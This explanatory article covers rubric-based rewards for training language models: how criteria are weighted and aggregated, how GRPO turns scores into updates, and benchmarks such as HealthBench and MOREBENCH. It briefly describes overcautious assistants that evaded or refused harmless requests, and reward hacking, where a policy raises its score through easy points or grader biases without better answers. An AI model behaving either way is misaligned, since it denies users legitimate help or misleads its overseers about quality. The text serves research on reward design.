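# Rubric-based rewards for open-ended text: how grading criteria are built, weighted by failure frequency and used in training

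## What a rubric reward is and how it trains a model

A rubric-based reward is a score used to train a language model, based on a written list of what a good response to a given prompt should contain and which faults it should avoid. A second language model reads each response and marks which criteria the response meets. A formula combines the marks into one score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Since 2025 developers have used the method for health advice, scientific explanation, chat and fiction, where many different answers can be good and no program can identify them.

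Training with rubric rewards is a form of reinforcement learning. A model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. The algorithm can use rewards from any source, so most of the difficulty is in finding a reliable source.

### Text without an answer key

In mathematics and programming, a short script can compute the reward. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Researchers call training with such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the overview *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Cameron R. Wolfe credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, partly because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned score. However, the method only works for tasks whose answers a fixed rule can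 check.

Two good replies to a question about chest pain may have hardly a sentence in common. Older automatic metrics count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, so they give a good reply a lower score for differing from the reference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and the quality of the reasoning as parts of a good answer to open-ended questions in fields such as medicine and science. A reply can do well on one of these and fail another. Hospital decisions are also difficult to grade because almost every plausible action looks reasonable and a patient's record shows only the one course that the care team took, as *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) describes.

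The usual substitute has been a reward model. People, or another model, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a network learns from many such choices to predict a score for any response. Each choice records which response was preferred, but not whether the reason was accuracy, tone or length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models of this kind tend to pick up on length, formatting and the annotators' own biases, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) adds that it is hard to tell from the score why a response did badly. A developer who revises the standard has to adjust the comparisons or collect them again.

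It is cheaper to ask a capable language model to rate each response from 1 to 10. But a score of 7 still doesn't show why the response lost three points, and the ratings are coarse and rather unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from the same judge and found that at least one in five ratings differed from the most common one. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred response above the rejected one only 50.1% of the time, and ties accounted for much of the rest.

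A finer scale does not prevent ties by itself. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge free to use any score from 0 to 100 used about 20 distinct values and gave identical scores to 67% of response pairs. When asked to compare tied pairs directly, the judge chose a side almost every time and was right in 78.5% of cases, so it could often tell apart responses it had scored the same. The problem varies with the model. On research-level mathematics, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that two Qwen judges' scores clustered near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges' scores were spread across the range. Ties matter for training because the commonly used algorithm learns only from score differences between responses to the same prompt.

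### Criteria, weights and verdicts

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for grading responses to one prompt or one kind of task. Each *criterion* is a statement that a response either meets or does not, and its *weight* is a number for how much it counts. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault. The *policy* is the language model being trained, and the *grader* is the language model that decides whether a response meets each criterion (many papers call it a judge or a verifier). *Aggregation* is the rule that combines the grader's verdicts into one reward.

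Gunjal and colleagues define a rubric as a set of criteria, each pairing a weight with a function that maps a prompt and a response to 0 or 1. The verifiable reward used for mathematics and code is a special case, with a single criterion of weight 1 that a program checks. Open-ended text needs more criteria, and a language model has to check them.

Some designs give partial credit for a criterion. The graders in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) answer yes, part or no, and those in Fan and Yoon's *MetaRubric* (2026) return scores between 0 and 1. Binary verdicts are still common. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The grader receives the prompt, the response and one criterion at a time, and returns a yes-or-no verdict with a short justification. The policy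 usually isn't given the criteria or the grader's verdicts and justifications. In the hospital system of Nagar and colleagues, it writes its answer from the patient's history and the question, without the rubric, and the training algorithm passes back only the final number.

Suppose a user writes that his father has had a tight chest for an hour and asks what to do. A small rubric for this prompt might read:

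- A, weight 5: tells him to call an ambulance now.
- B, weight 3: lists the symptoms to report on the call.
- C, weight 2: advises keeping the father seated and at rest.
- D, weight −4: recommends giving him someone else's prescription heart medicine.

The policy produces three responses. Response 1 meets A and C. Response 2 meets A, B and C but also recommends the medicine, which is fault D. Response 3 is an apology with no advice, so it meets none of A, B or C and avoids D.

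### Two ways to add up the points

The *earned-points* formula adds the weights of everything the grader marks as present, faults included, and divides by the total positive weight:

$$R_{\text{earned}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the grader finds that the response meets the criterion's description and 0 otherwise. The clip raises any negative result to 0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how aggregation affects clinical answers, calls this formula the standard choice. Nagar and colleagues use it with weights from −10 to +10. They explain that dividing by the positive weights alone lets faults lower a score without raising the maximum for a response that has none.

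The *avoidance-credit* formula pays for faults that a response stays clear of. Mahmoud and colleagues add the weights of the positive criteria met to the absolute weights of the faults avoided, and divide by the total absolute weight:

$$R_{\text{avoid}} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i s_i + \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} |w_i|(1-s_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Gunjal and colleagues get much the same result through wording. They phrase each pitfall positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and give it a positive weight, so a response earns points by avoiding the pitfall.

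For the chest-pain rubric the positive weights sum to 10 and the absolute weights to 14.

| Response | Criteria met | Fault D | Earned-points reward | Avoidance-credit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | avoided | 7/10 = 0.70 | 11/14 = 0.79 |
| 2 | A, B, C | committed | 6/10 = 0.60 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| 3 | none | avoided | 0/10 = 0 | 4/14 = 0.29 |

Both formulas rank the responses in the same order. They differ most on Response 3, which gives the worried son no help but still gets 0.29 under avoidance credit, the same as a blank response would. Fan and Yoon remove this credit with an offset. They subtract the points a response earns just for having no faults (4 here) and divide by the rest of the total (14 − 4 = 10), which brings the three rewards back to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.

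Before clipping, the two rewards differ only by a shift and a change of scale, which are the same for every response to a given prompt. If $P$ is the total positive weight of a rubric and $N$ is the total absolute weight of its faults, the avoidance-credit reward equals $(P \cdot R_{\text{earned}} + N)/(P+N)$, where $R_{\text{earned}}$ is the earned-points reward. For this prompt, that is $(10 R_{\text{earned}} + 4)/14$.

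The two formulas are no longer equivalent when negative totals are clipped to 0. A fourth response might recommend the medicine and say nothing else. Its earned-points total is −4, which clipping raises to 0, the same reward the harmless apology gets. Avoidance credit gives the dangerous answer 0 and the apology 0.29, so it separates the two but also rewards an empty answer.

### From rewards to an update

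Most work on rubric rewards trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt, called the *response group*, and uses their average reward as the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. Rubric studies tend to use fewer, perhaps because every response needs grading. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sampled 8.

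The algorithm then converts each reward into an *advantage*, the distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The earned-points rewards 0.70, 0.60 and 0 have a mean of 0.433 and a population standard deviation of 0.309. Response 1 therefore gets an advantage of about +0.86, Response 2 about +0.54 and Response 3 about −1.40. Fan and Yoon use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size. This would give advantages of +0.70, +0.44 and −1.14, with the same signs and proportions.

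The avoidance-credit rewards lead to the same advantages, because subtracting the mean cancels the shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. The 0.29 reward for an empty answer is therefore harmless inside a plain GRPO group. It matters if a developer treats the average reward as a measure of quality, or multiplies the reward by another factor before computing advantages. Fan and Yoon multiply it by a factor for relevance, coherence and concision.

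The update makes the policy more likely to use the wording of Response 1 on similar prompts. It pushes somewhat less strongly toward Response 2, and most strongly of all away from Response 3. *DeepSeekMath* limits each step in two ways. Its objective stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved a set fraction from its value at sampling (20% in Fan and Yoon's configuration), and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of the model. Rubric studies sometimes drop that penalty, as Fan and Yoon do.

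A response's advantage depends on the rewards of the other responses in its group. If an ideal answer with a reward of 1.00 replaced Response 3, the average would rise to 0.77. Responses 1 and 2 would then fall below the average, and the update would make both less likely, even though their text had not changed. If all three responses earned the same reward, as they would from a judge that rates everything 7, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* therefore recommends that a reward for GRPO differ whenever the responses differ in quality, rise with better rubric performance, and keep partial credit instead of reducing it to pass or fail.

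Response 2 earns a positive advantage despite recommending someone else's heart medicine, because B and C add 5 points and D subtracts only 4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation: under a weighted sum, a policy can make up for a critical failure by collecting easier points. The weights determine how far this goes. With −7 on D instead of −4, Response 2 would score 0.30, below the group average of 0.33, and the update would make it less likely. In the simplest systems, the weights stay as the rubric's writer set them, but some developers adjust them during training based on the policy's failures.

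A rubric reward is a proxy for the quality the rubric's writer had in mind. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving that quality, or while making it worse. A policy can do this by earning points that the rubric does offer, as in Response 2, or by getting credit from the grader for things the response does not contain.

GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. In Response 2, the sentences about the ambulance and the medicine both get +0.54. The grader judged each criterion separately, but those verdicts were combined into one score, so the update can't distinguish the words that gained points from those that lost them. Training can correct for this only over many groups, where bad advice should appear more often in responses that score below average, and its probability should fall.

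Two papers try to keep the detail about individual criteria. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains an additional model to estimate which tokens bear on which criterion, so two responses with the same total can receive different token-level updates. Its method beat every baseline in the paper's instruction-following experiments. *CoCA* (2026) gives each criterion a positive or negative amount of credit and distributes it over the relevant tokens while preserving its average over the response. In Response 2, such a method could assign D's negative credit to the sentence about the medicine and A's positive credit to the call for an ambulance.

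## Rules, checklists and expert-written rubrics up to mid-2025

Developers began using written criteria to train language models in 2022, with one short list that applied to every prompt. Over the next three years, they made the criteria narrower and easier to check. By May 2025, physicians had written a separate rubric for each of 5,000 health conversations, and within months developers were training models with rubrics of that kind.

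### One constitution for every prompt

Anthropic had been training its assistant to avoid harm by having crowdworkers compare pairs of responses. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems with this method. First, tens of thousands of comparisons don't give people a standard they can read. Second, the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused controversial questions and, after one objectionable query, could keep evading questions for the rest of the conversation.

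Their alternative was a list of about ten principles, which they called a constitution. People wrote the principles in plain English and a language model applied them. Under one principle, which Anthropic (2023) later quoted, the model had to pick the less harmful of two responses, choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

In the first of two training stages, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that crowdworkers had written to draw out harmful replies. The model then criticized its answer using a principle, rewrote it, and repeated the cycle with other principles drawn at random. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, for instance, the model first recommended an app, then noted that this would invade the neighbor's privacy, and finally advised against getting into the network. The final rewrites were used to train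 a pretrained model to produce similar answers.

In the second stage, that model produced two responses to each prompt, and a language model picked the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used its score as the reward. They had some reason to trust a language model's choices, because on 438 test comparisons the largest models performed nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels when asked to reason step by step.

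Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained to be harmless using human labels. But they had been instructed to favor the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, and the method was designed to reduce evasiveness.

During reinforcement learning, the principles reached the policy only through the preference model's score, which did not show which principle a response had broken. The principles were also the same for every prompt. Shan and Shao compare a constitution to a prior in probability, a set of expectations fixed before anyone sees the prompt, and a rubric to those expectations updated once the prompt is known.

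### Yes-or-no rules with fitted weights

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI raised this objection in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They wanted to specify exactly which requests a model should refuse and in what style. Vague instructions had also misled human raters, some of whom, when ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, favored those that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries.

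The researchers broke their policy into *propositions*, statements about a response that a grader can answer with yes or no. Among them are that the response contains a short apology, that it states an inability to comply, that it criticizes the user's request or values, that it complies with at least part of the request, and that it gives a complete and accurate answer. Whether a proposition is desirable depends on the type of request, as in this simplified version of the ranking rules:

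| Type of request | Ideal | Less good | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be refused | refuses without judging the user | refuses but judges the user | complies |
| Should be answered | complies with a full answer | complies with a poor answer | does not comply |

A third type covers requests for methods of self-harm, where the ideal reply declines but acknowledges the user's distress.

Mu and colleagues split the policy into propositions because they had noticed that language models classify more accurately when asked specific questions. For example, a model can tell whether a text contains an apology more reliably than it can rate the text against a long policy. Accuracy still depended heavily on the grader's size. Against the researchers' own labels, the smallest grader averaged 43.8% accuracy across propositions, which is worse than chance, and the largest averaged 93.6%.

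In the chest-pain rubric of the previous section, the writer simply chose the weights. Mu and colleagues fitted theirs to data. They added the rule-based reward to the score of an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Most of the features $\phi_i$ are the grader's probabilities that individual propositions are true. The rest are probabilities that the response belongs to a class such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". Each type of request has 18 to 23 features.

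To find the weights $w_i$, the researchers needed responses whose correct order they already knew. For each of about 6,700 prompts a language model wrote four. If the prompt called for a refusal, these were one perfect refusal, two refusals with deliberate flaws, and one response with the forbidden content. For every pair with a better and a worse response, the fitting procedure then minimized

$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better}))$$

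This loss is zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a response with forbidden content and 1.5 to a polite refusal. The refusal scores 0.5 lower, so the loss is 1.5. A weight of −1.5 on compliance lowers the harmful response's score to 0.5, which puts the refusal exactly 1 point ahead and brings the loss to zero. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. People labeled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. Sparrow, an earlier rule-based system, required more than 14,000 conversations with human annotations.

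The researchers then compared three large models, judging the responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Training data | Free of disallowed content | Free of needless refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The model trained with human labels was the safest, but it refused about one harmless request in seven. Part of that gap may come from this particular set of labels. In a first run, the model trained on them refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation because annotators had supplied too few examples of refusals that deserved a low rank, and the researchers had to repair the data. The evaluation was also fairly small, with 283 prompts that called for an answer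 and 70 that called for a refusal.

In this design the grader's verdicts go into the reward without a preference model in between, as they do in later rubric rewards. But the rules are still written for a type of request. They can cover the style of a refusal, which a developer can describe in advance, but they wouldn't be enough for a question about a particular patient's medicine.

Researchers who built graders for evaluation also wrote down standards. According to Shan and Shao's survey, the Prometheus project trained evaluator models to apply a rubric supplied by the user, and FLASK rated separate skills instead of overall quality. The survey also compares the formats this work produced. Checklist items are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques carry more detail but are hard to turn into a number. Scales that describe each level fall somewhere in between.

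### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 as a test. A model writes the next reply in a conversation about health, and a grader scores the reply against a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation. The 262 physicians had practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

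Language models generated most of the conversations. Others came from search queries and deliberate attempts to make a model fail, according to *ClinConsensus*, a later medical benchmark (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI filtered all the conversations for quality and selected difficult ones.

HealthBench's rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and a reply in another conversation loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. In the part of HealthBench used in that paper, about 30% of criteria carry negative points.

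Every criterion also belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals, questions without a settled answer, and prompts that leave out something the model should ask about.

Scoring uses the earned-points formula from the previous section, and the grader, GPT-4.1, checks each criterion in a separate request. Zheng and colleagues call this scoring compensatory because it sets no minimum that a reply must reach. A reply that recommends the double dose of warfarin can still outscore a cautious one if it earns enough points on other criteria.

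Negative points can also hide differences between low scores, because totals below 0 are clipped to 0. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) tested methods for training open models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on HealthBench's official subset of its 1,000 hardest prompts. Nearly every method's score was clipped to 0, so the researchers had to add an unclipped score to tell the methods apart.

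Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 *consensus criteria* recur across many. One covers whether a reply refers an emergency to urgent care. In the set that Agnoli and colleagues graded, 6,152 of 41,180 criteria (about 15%) were consensus criteria. They matter out of proportion to their number because OpenAI used them to check the grader.

### How well the grader agrees with physicians

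To test GPT-4.1, OpenAI had physicians grade model responses against the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Typically two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The usual measure of agreement here is macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for "met" and another for "not met". Each score falls when a grader misses cases where that answer is right or gives the answer too often. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always said "met" would be right in 77% of cases but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in OpenAI's test and 0.707 when Agnoli and colleagues repeated it on 3,000 examples. Physicians compared with one another scored 0.681.

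So GPT-4.1 disagrees with a physician about as often as a second physician would. This makes it a reasonable substitute for a single physician, but where two physicians disagree, there is no settled answer to match. The test also covers only the consensus criteria. The conversation-specific ones may well be easier to grade, since a double dose of warfarin is a concrete thing to look for, but these agreement figures don't show whether they are.

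Little of the disagreement seems to come from strict or lenient physicians, or from badly worded criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that the physician's identity explains 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. When they removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being applied explains 15.8% of the variation in whether a response passes, but at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree about it. More evaluative wording is associated with very slightly more disagreement.

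Most of the variation (81.8%) is specific to the individual case. With about two verdicts per case, this share mixes real differences of opinion with slips that a physician might not repeat. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant context, which a benchmark's designers could address. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. However, missing context explains only around 3% of the variation, so clearer prompts would reduce disagreement only a little.

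### HealthBench and its successors in late 2026

At the launch, OpenAI reported that its newest models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored answers written by physicians, according to The Decoder. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google Search and graded the AI-written summaries that appear above the results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. When a rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of summaries made that claim. The summaries averaged 283 words, and the format gave no chance to ask the user questions, which probably explains some of the missing points.

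HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, replaces the mostly synthetic conversations with ones that physicians wrote while using ChatGPT for Clinicians. The conversations cover care consultations, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians write and revise each rubric over three phases, according to the paper's abstract. The set has 525 cases. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports results on it as a length-adjusted score from 0 to 100.

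The adjustment responds to a weakness of long rubrics, which give longer replies more chances to meet a criterion. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, notes that wordier models tend to score higher on HealthBench. But in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, the correlation between a reply's length and its HealthBench score stayed between −0.08 and 0.08, although the methods' average reply lengths covered a fairly narrow range, from about 1,150 to 1,700 characters.

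As of July 2026, LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* leaderboard lists only three models, with GPT-5.6 Sol in first place and length-adjusted scores from 55.7 to 60.5. These figures are second-hand and aren't comparable with scores on the original HealthBench, but they suggest that models still had room to improve on the harder set.

Other successors test more than conversation. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also includes, gives an AI agent 100 tasks in electronic health records. A program checks whether the record ends up in the right state, and a rubric covers the reasoning and documentation.

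### How experts write and weigh criteria

The developers of *MOREBENCH* recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas. The instructions ask for at least 20 criteria per dilemma. Each one should be objective, specific to the situation and limited to a single point. Together they should cover every important consideration without overlapping. The writer files each criterion under one of five headings, such as identifying the relevant considerations or avoiding harmful advice, and gives it a weight from a scale with six values:

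| Weight | Meaning | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | critically important | 32.8% |
| +2 | important | 45.9% |
| +1 | slightly important | 12.6% |
| −1 | slightly detrimental | 0.7% |
| −2 | detrimental | 2.4% |
| −3 | critically detrimental | 5.5% |

The experts rarely used the smaller positive or negative weights. Nearly four in five criteria are worth +2 or +3, and the relatively few faults they recorded were usually critical. The developers give responses credit for each fault they avoid ("avoidance credit"), so with weights distributed as in the table, a blank response would get roughly 10 points out of 100.

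In *MOREBENCH*, a second expert reviews each rubric and can add or change criteria before the research team checks it. This review doesn't measure how similar two experts' rubrics would be if they wrote them independently. *MOREBENCH* does report agreement on grading. Two experts who judged the same responses against finished criteria had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

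The researchers also checked whether the rubrics favor one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Zheng and colleagues standardized the length of the rubric instead. In a pilot for *ClinConsensus*, their benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, short rubrics missed core content and long ones scattered the assessment across minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so the team fixed the number at 30. The physicians could draw on a bank of 73 general criteria while writing the specific ones. For a possible emergency, the bank asks whether the reply:

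- puts the warning signs that call for immediate care at the beginning;
- recommends care in urgent terms, without vague or soothing language;
- keeps that advice short, so that background information doesn't bury it;
- asks for the details that would decide whether this is an emergency, or else gives separate advice for each possibility;
- recommends care only on reasonable medical grounds, so that a minor complaint doesn't cause alarm.

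The last item limits the second. A model that sent everyone to hospital would satisfy one and fail the other.

*ClinConsensus* weights all 30 criteria equally. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can't reflect how serious different errors are, and they leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

Physicians also answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers. The average answer met 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Eleven leading language models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of criteria on the full benchmark, equivalent to 12 to 16 out of 30. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-5.1 graded the models and most of the participating physicians were still residents. Still, the physicians met only about a third of the criteria, which seem to describe a more exhaustive answer than a doctor would normally write. A model trained on such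 a rubric would learn to write exhaustive answers too.

Grading against finished criteria has become cheap. *MOREBENCH* compared graders on 7,176 response-criterion pairs. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort was the most accurate, with a macro-F1 of 77.5 out of 100 in its weakest category, and cost \$156. The open model GPT-oss-120b reached 76.3 for \$1.91, so *MOREBENCH* used it.

Writing the criteria is still expensive. Each *ClinConsensus* case took a physician 8 to 16 hours, depending on its difficulty, and a reviewer another 2 to 4. The total for 2,500 cases was roughly 35,000 to 40,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues estimate the total cost at about RMB 1.6 million, or RMB 640 per case. That works out to little more than RMB 40 an hour, which looks low for physicians, so the true cost of a rubric may be higher.

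## The first rubrics used as training rewards, July and August 2025

Paying physicians to write every rubric can make sense for a test of a few thousand cases, but it is too expensive for a training set of 20,000 or 100,000 prompts. Three papers from the summer of 2025 avoided this expense by having language models write some or all of the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had a model turn reference answers into rubrics. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, drew a checklist from each user's instructions. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a model to write in a less mechanical style.

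### Turning a reference answer into a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues started with about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics. The models had instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria per question and wrote 7.5 on average. Each criterion had to make sense by itself, so that a grader with no medical or scientific training could apply it without looking anything up.

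The writing model gave every criterion an importance label and a number. Gunjal and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the numbers with four fixed values:

| Label | Meaning | Model's number | Value in training | Share of medical criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | a critical fact or safety check | 5 | 1.0 | 30.7% |
| Important | key reasoning or completeness | 3 to 4 | 0.7 | 34.1% |
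| Optional | helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.3 | 22.1% |
| Pitfall | a common mistake or omission | −1 or −2 | 0.9 | 13.1% |

The value for pitfalls is positive because a response earns it by avoiding the mistake.

One medical question describes a man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends about 150 at first, because a rapid correction can cause complications. GPT-4o turned this into seven criteria. Two essential criteria require using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq. Three important ones cover the reason for a partial correction, the calculation steps and the patient's own values. An optional criterion covers what the blood values mean, and a pitfall criterion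 covers the risk of correcting too fast.

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning such a rubric into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the grader judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the sum of the values of the criteria met, divided by the sum for all criteria. For the bicarbonate rubric, the sum for all criteria is 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 5.3.

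Suppose a response calculates correctly, explains why the first dose should be partial, and then recommends 400 mEq. It fails one criterion and scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, although its answer to the question is wrong. Under the instructions for writing medical rubrics, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but the formula deducts less than a fifth of the reward.

In *implicit aggregation*, the grader receives the whole rubric with its labels and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The grader can give a response a 2 for the wrong dose alone. This method also takes less compute, since grading 16 responses on an average of 7.5 criteria each requires 16 ratings instead of the 120 verdicts needed for explicit aggregation. However, the developer can't see which criteria a response met, and responses in the same group may again tie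 because the scale has only ten points.

### Gains on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini graded its responses during 300 steps of GRPO. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model with three other rewards for comparison:

- a direct rating, in which the grader scores the response from 1 to 10 without a rubric;
- a reference rating, in which the grader also sees the reference answer;
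- a generic rubric of four equally weighted criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors, applied to every prompt.

The model trained with implicit aggregation scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than the one trained on direct ratings, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain on a score of 20 out of 100 would be about 6 points. The advantage over the model trained with the reference rating was small. The generic rubric did worse than the question-specific ones. Gunjal and colleagues say this is because it missed what each prompt required and how responses were likely to fail.

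GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the HealthBench answers. If the policy had learned to exploit that grader's biases, its HealthBench score would have risen too. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to attribute to grader bias, because scoring only requires comparing the chosen option with the correct one.

Implicit aggregation beat explicit aggregation overall, and Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weighted sums potentially brittle. Explicit aggregation is still standard, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It is easier to inspect, and methods that adjust each criterion's weight during training need a verdict on each one.

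### Where the gains came from

Gunjal and colleagues compared HealthBench's physician-written rubrics with rubrics written by o3-mini. They trained on 3,500 of the benchmark's conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
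| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

The three rubric rows use implicit aggregation. Showing the grader a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points without any rubric. Turning the same kind of answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. A rubric written without a reference answer did no better than a plain rating with a reference answer; the 0.3-point difference is too small to mean much. These numbers don't support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even their weakest rubric method is significantly better than the reference rating.

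Rubrics that a model wrote from good answers matched the physicians' rubrics, which is the most useful result for anyone who has to pay for rubrics. The method depends on having those answers, which may come with medical questions, but a request for a short story has no single answer to derive the criteria from.

Which model wrote the rubrics mattered less. When rubrics were written without reference answers, GPT-4o's led to a score of 34.2%, and those from five other models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. Among those five, larger models did not always write better rubrics, as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's were slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one's.

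Gunjal and colleagues then removed parts of the rubric:

| Rubric | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| Complete | 37.2% |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Without importance labels | 38.8% |

Including the less important criteria helped, but the labels and the pitfalls did not. The complete setup, apparently the same in both comparisons, scored 35.9% in the earlier one and 37.2% here, so differences of about a point may be chance. On this evidence, a developer could weight every criterion equally without losing performance.

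Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls made no difference because a model can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make. The wording may also have contributed. Their scoring assumes that pitfalls are worded positively, but they told the model that wrote the pitfalls to begin each one with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so a grader that took it literally would mark it as met when the response left the risks out.

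### Smaller graders

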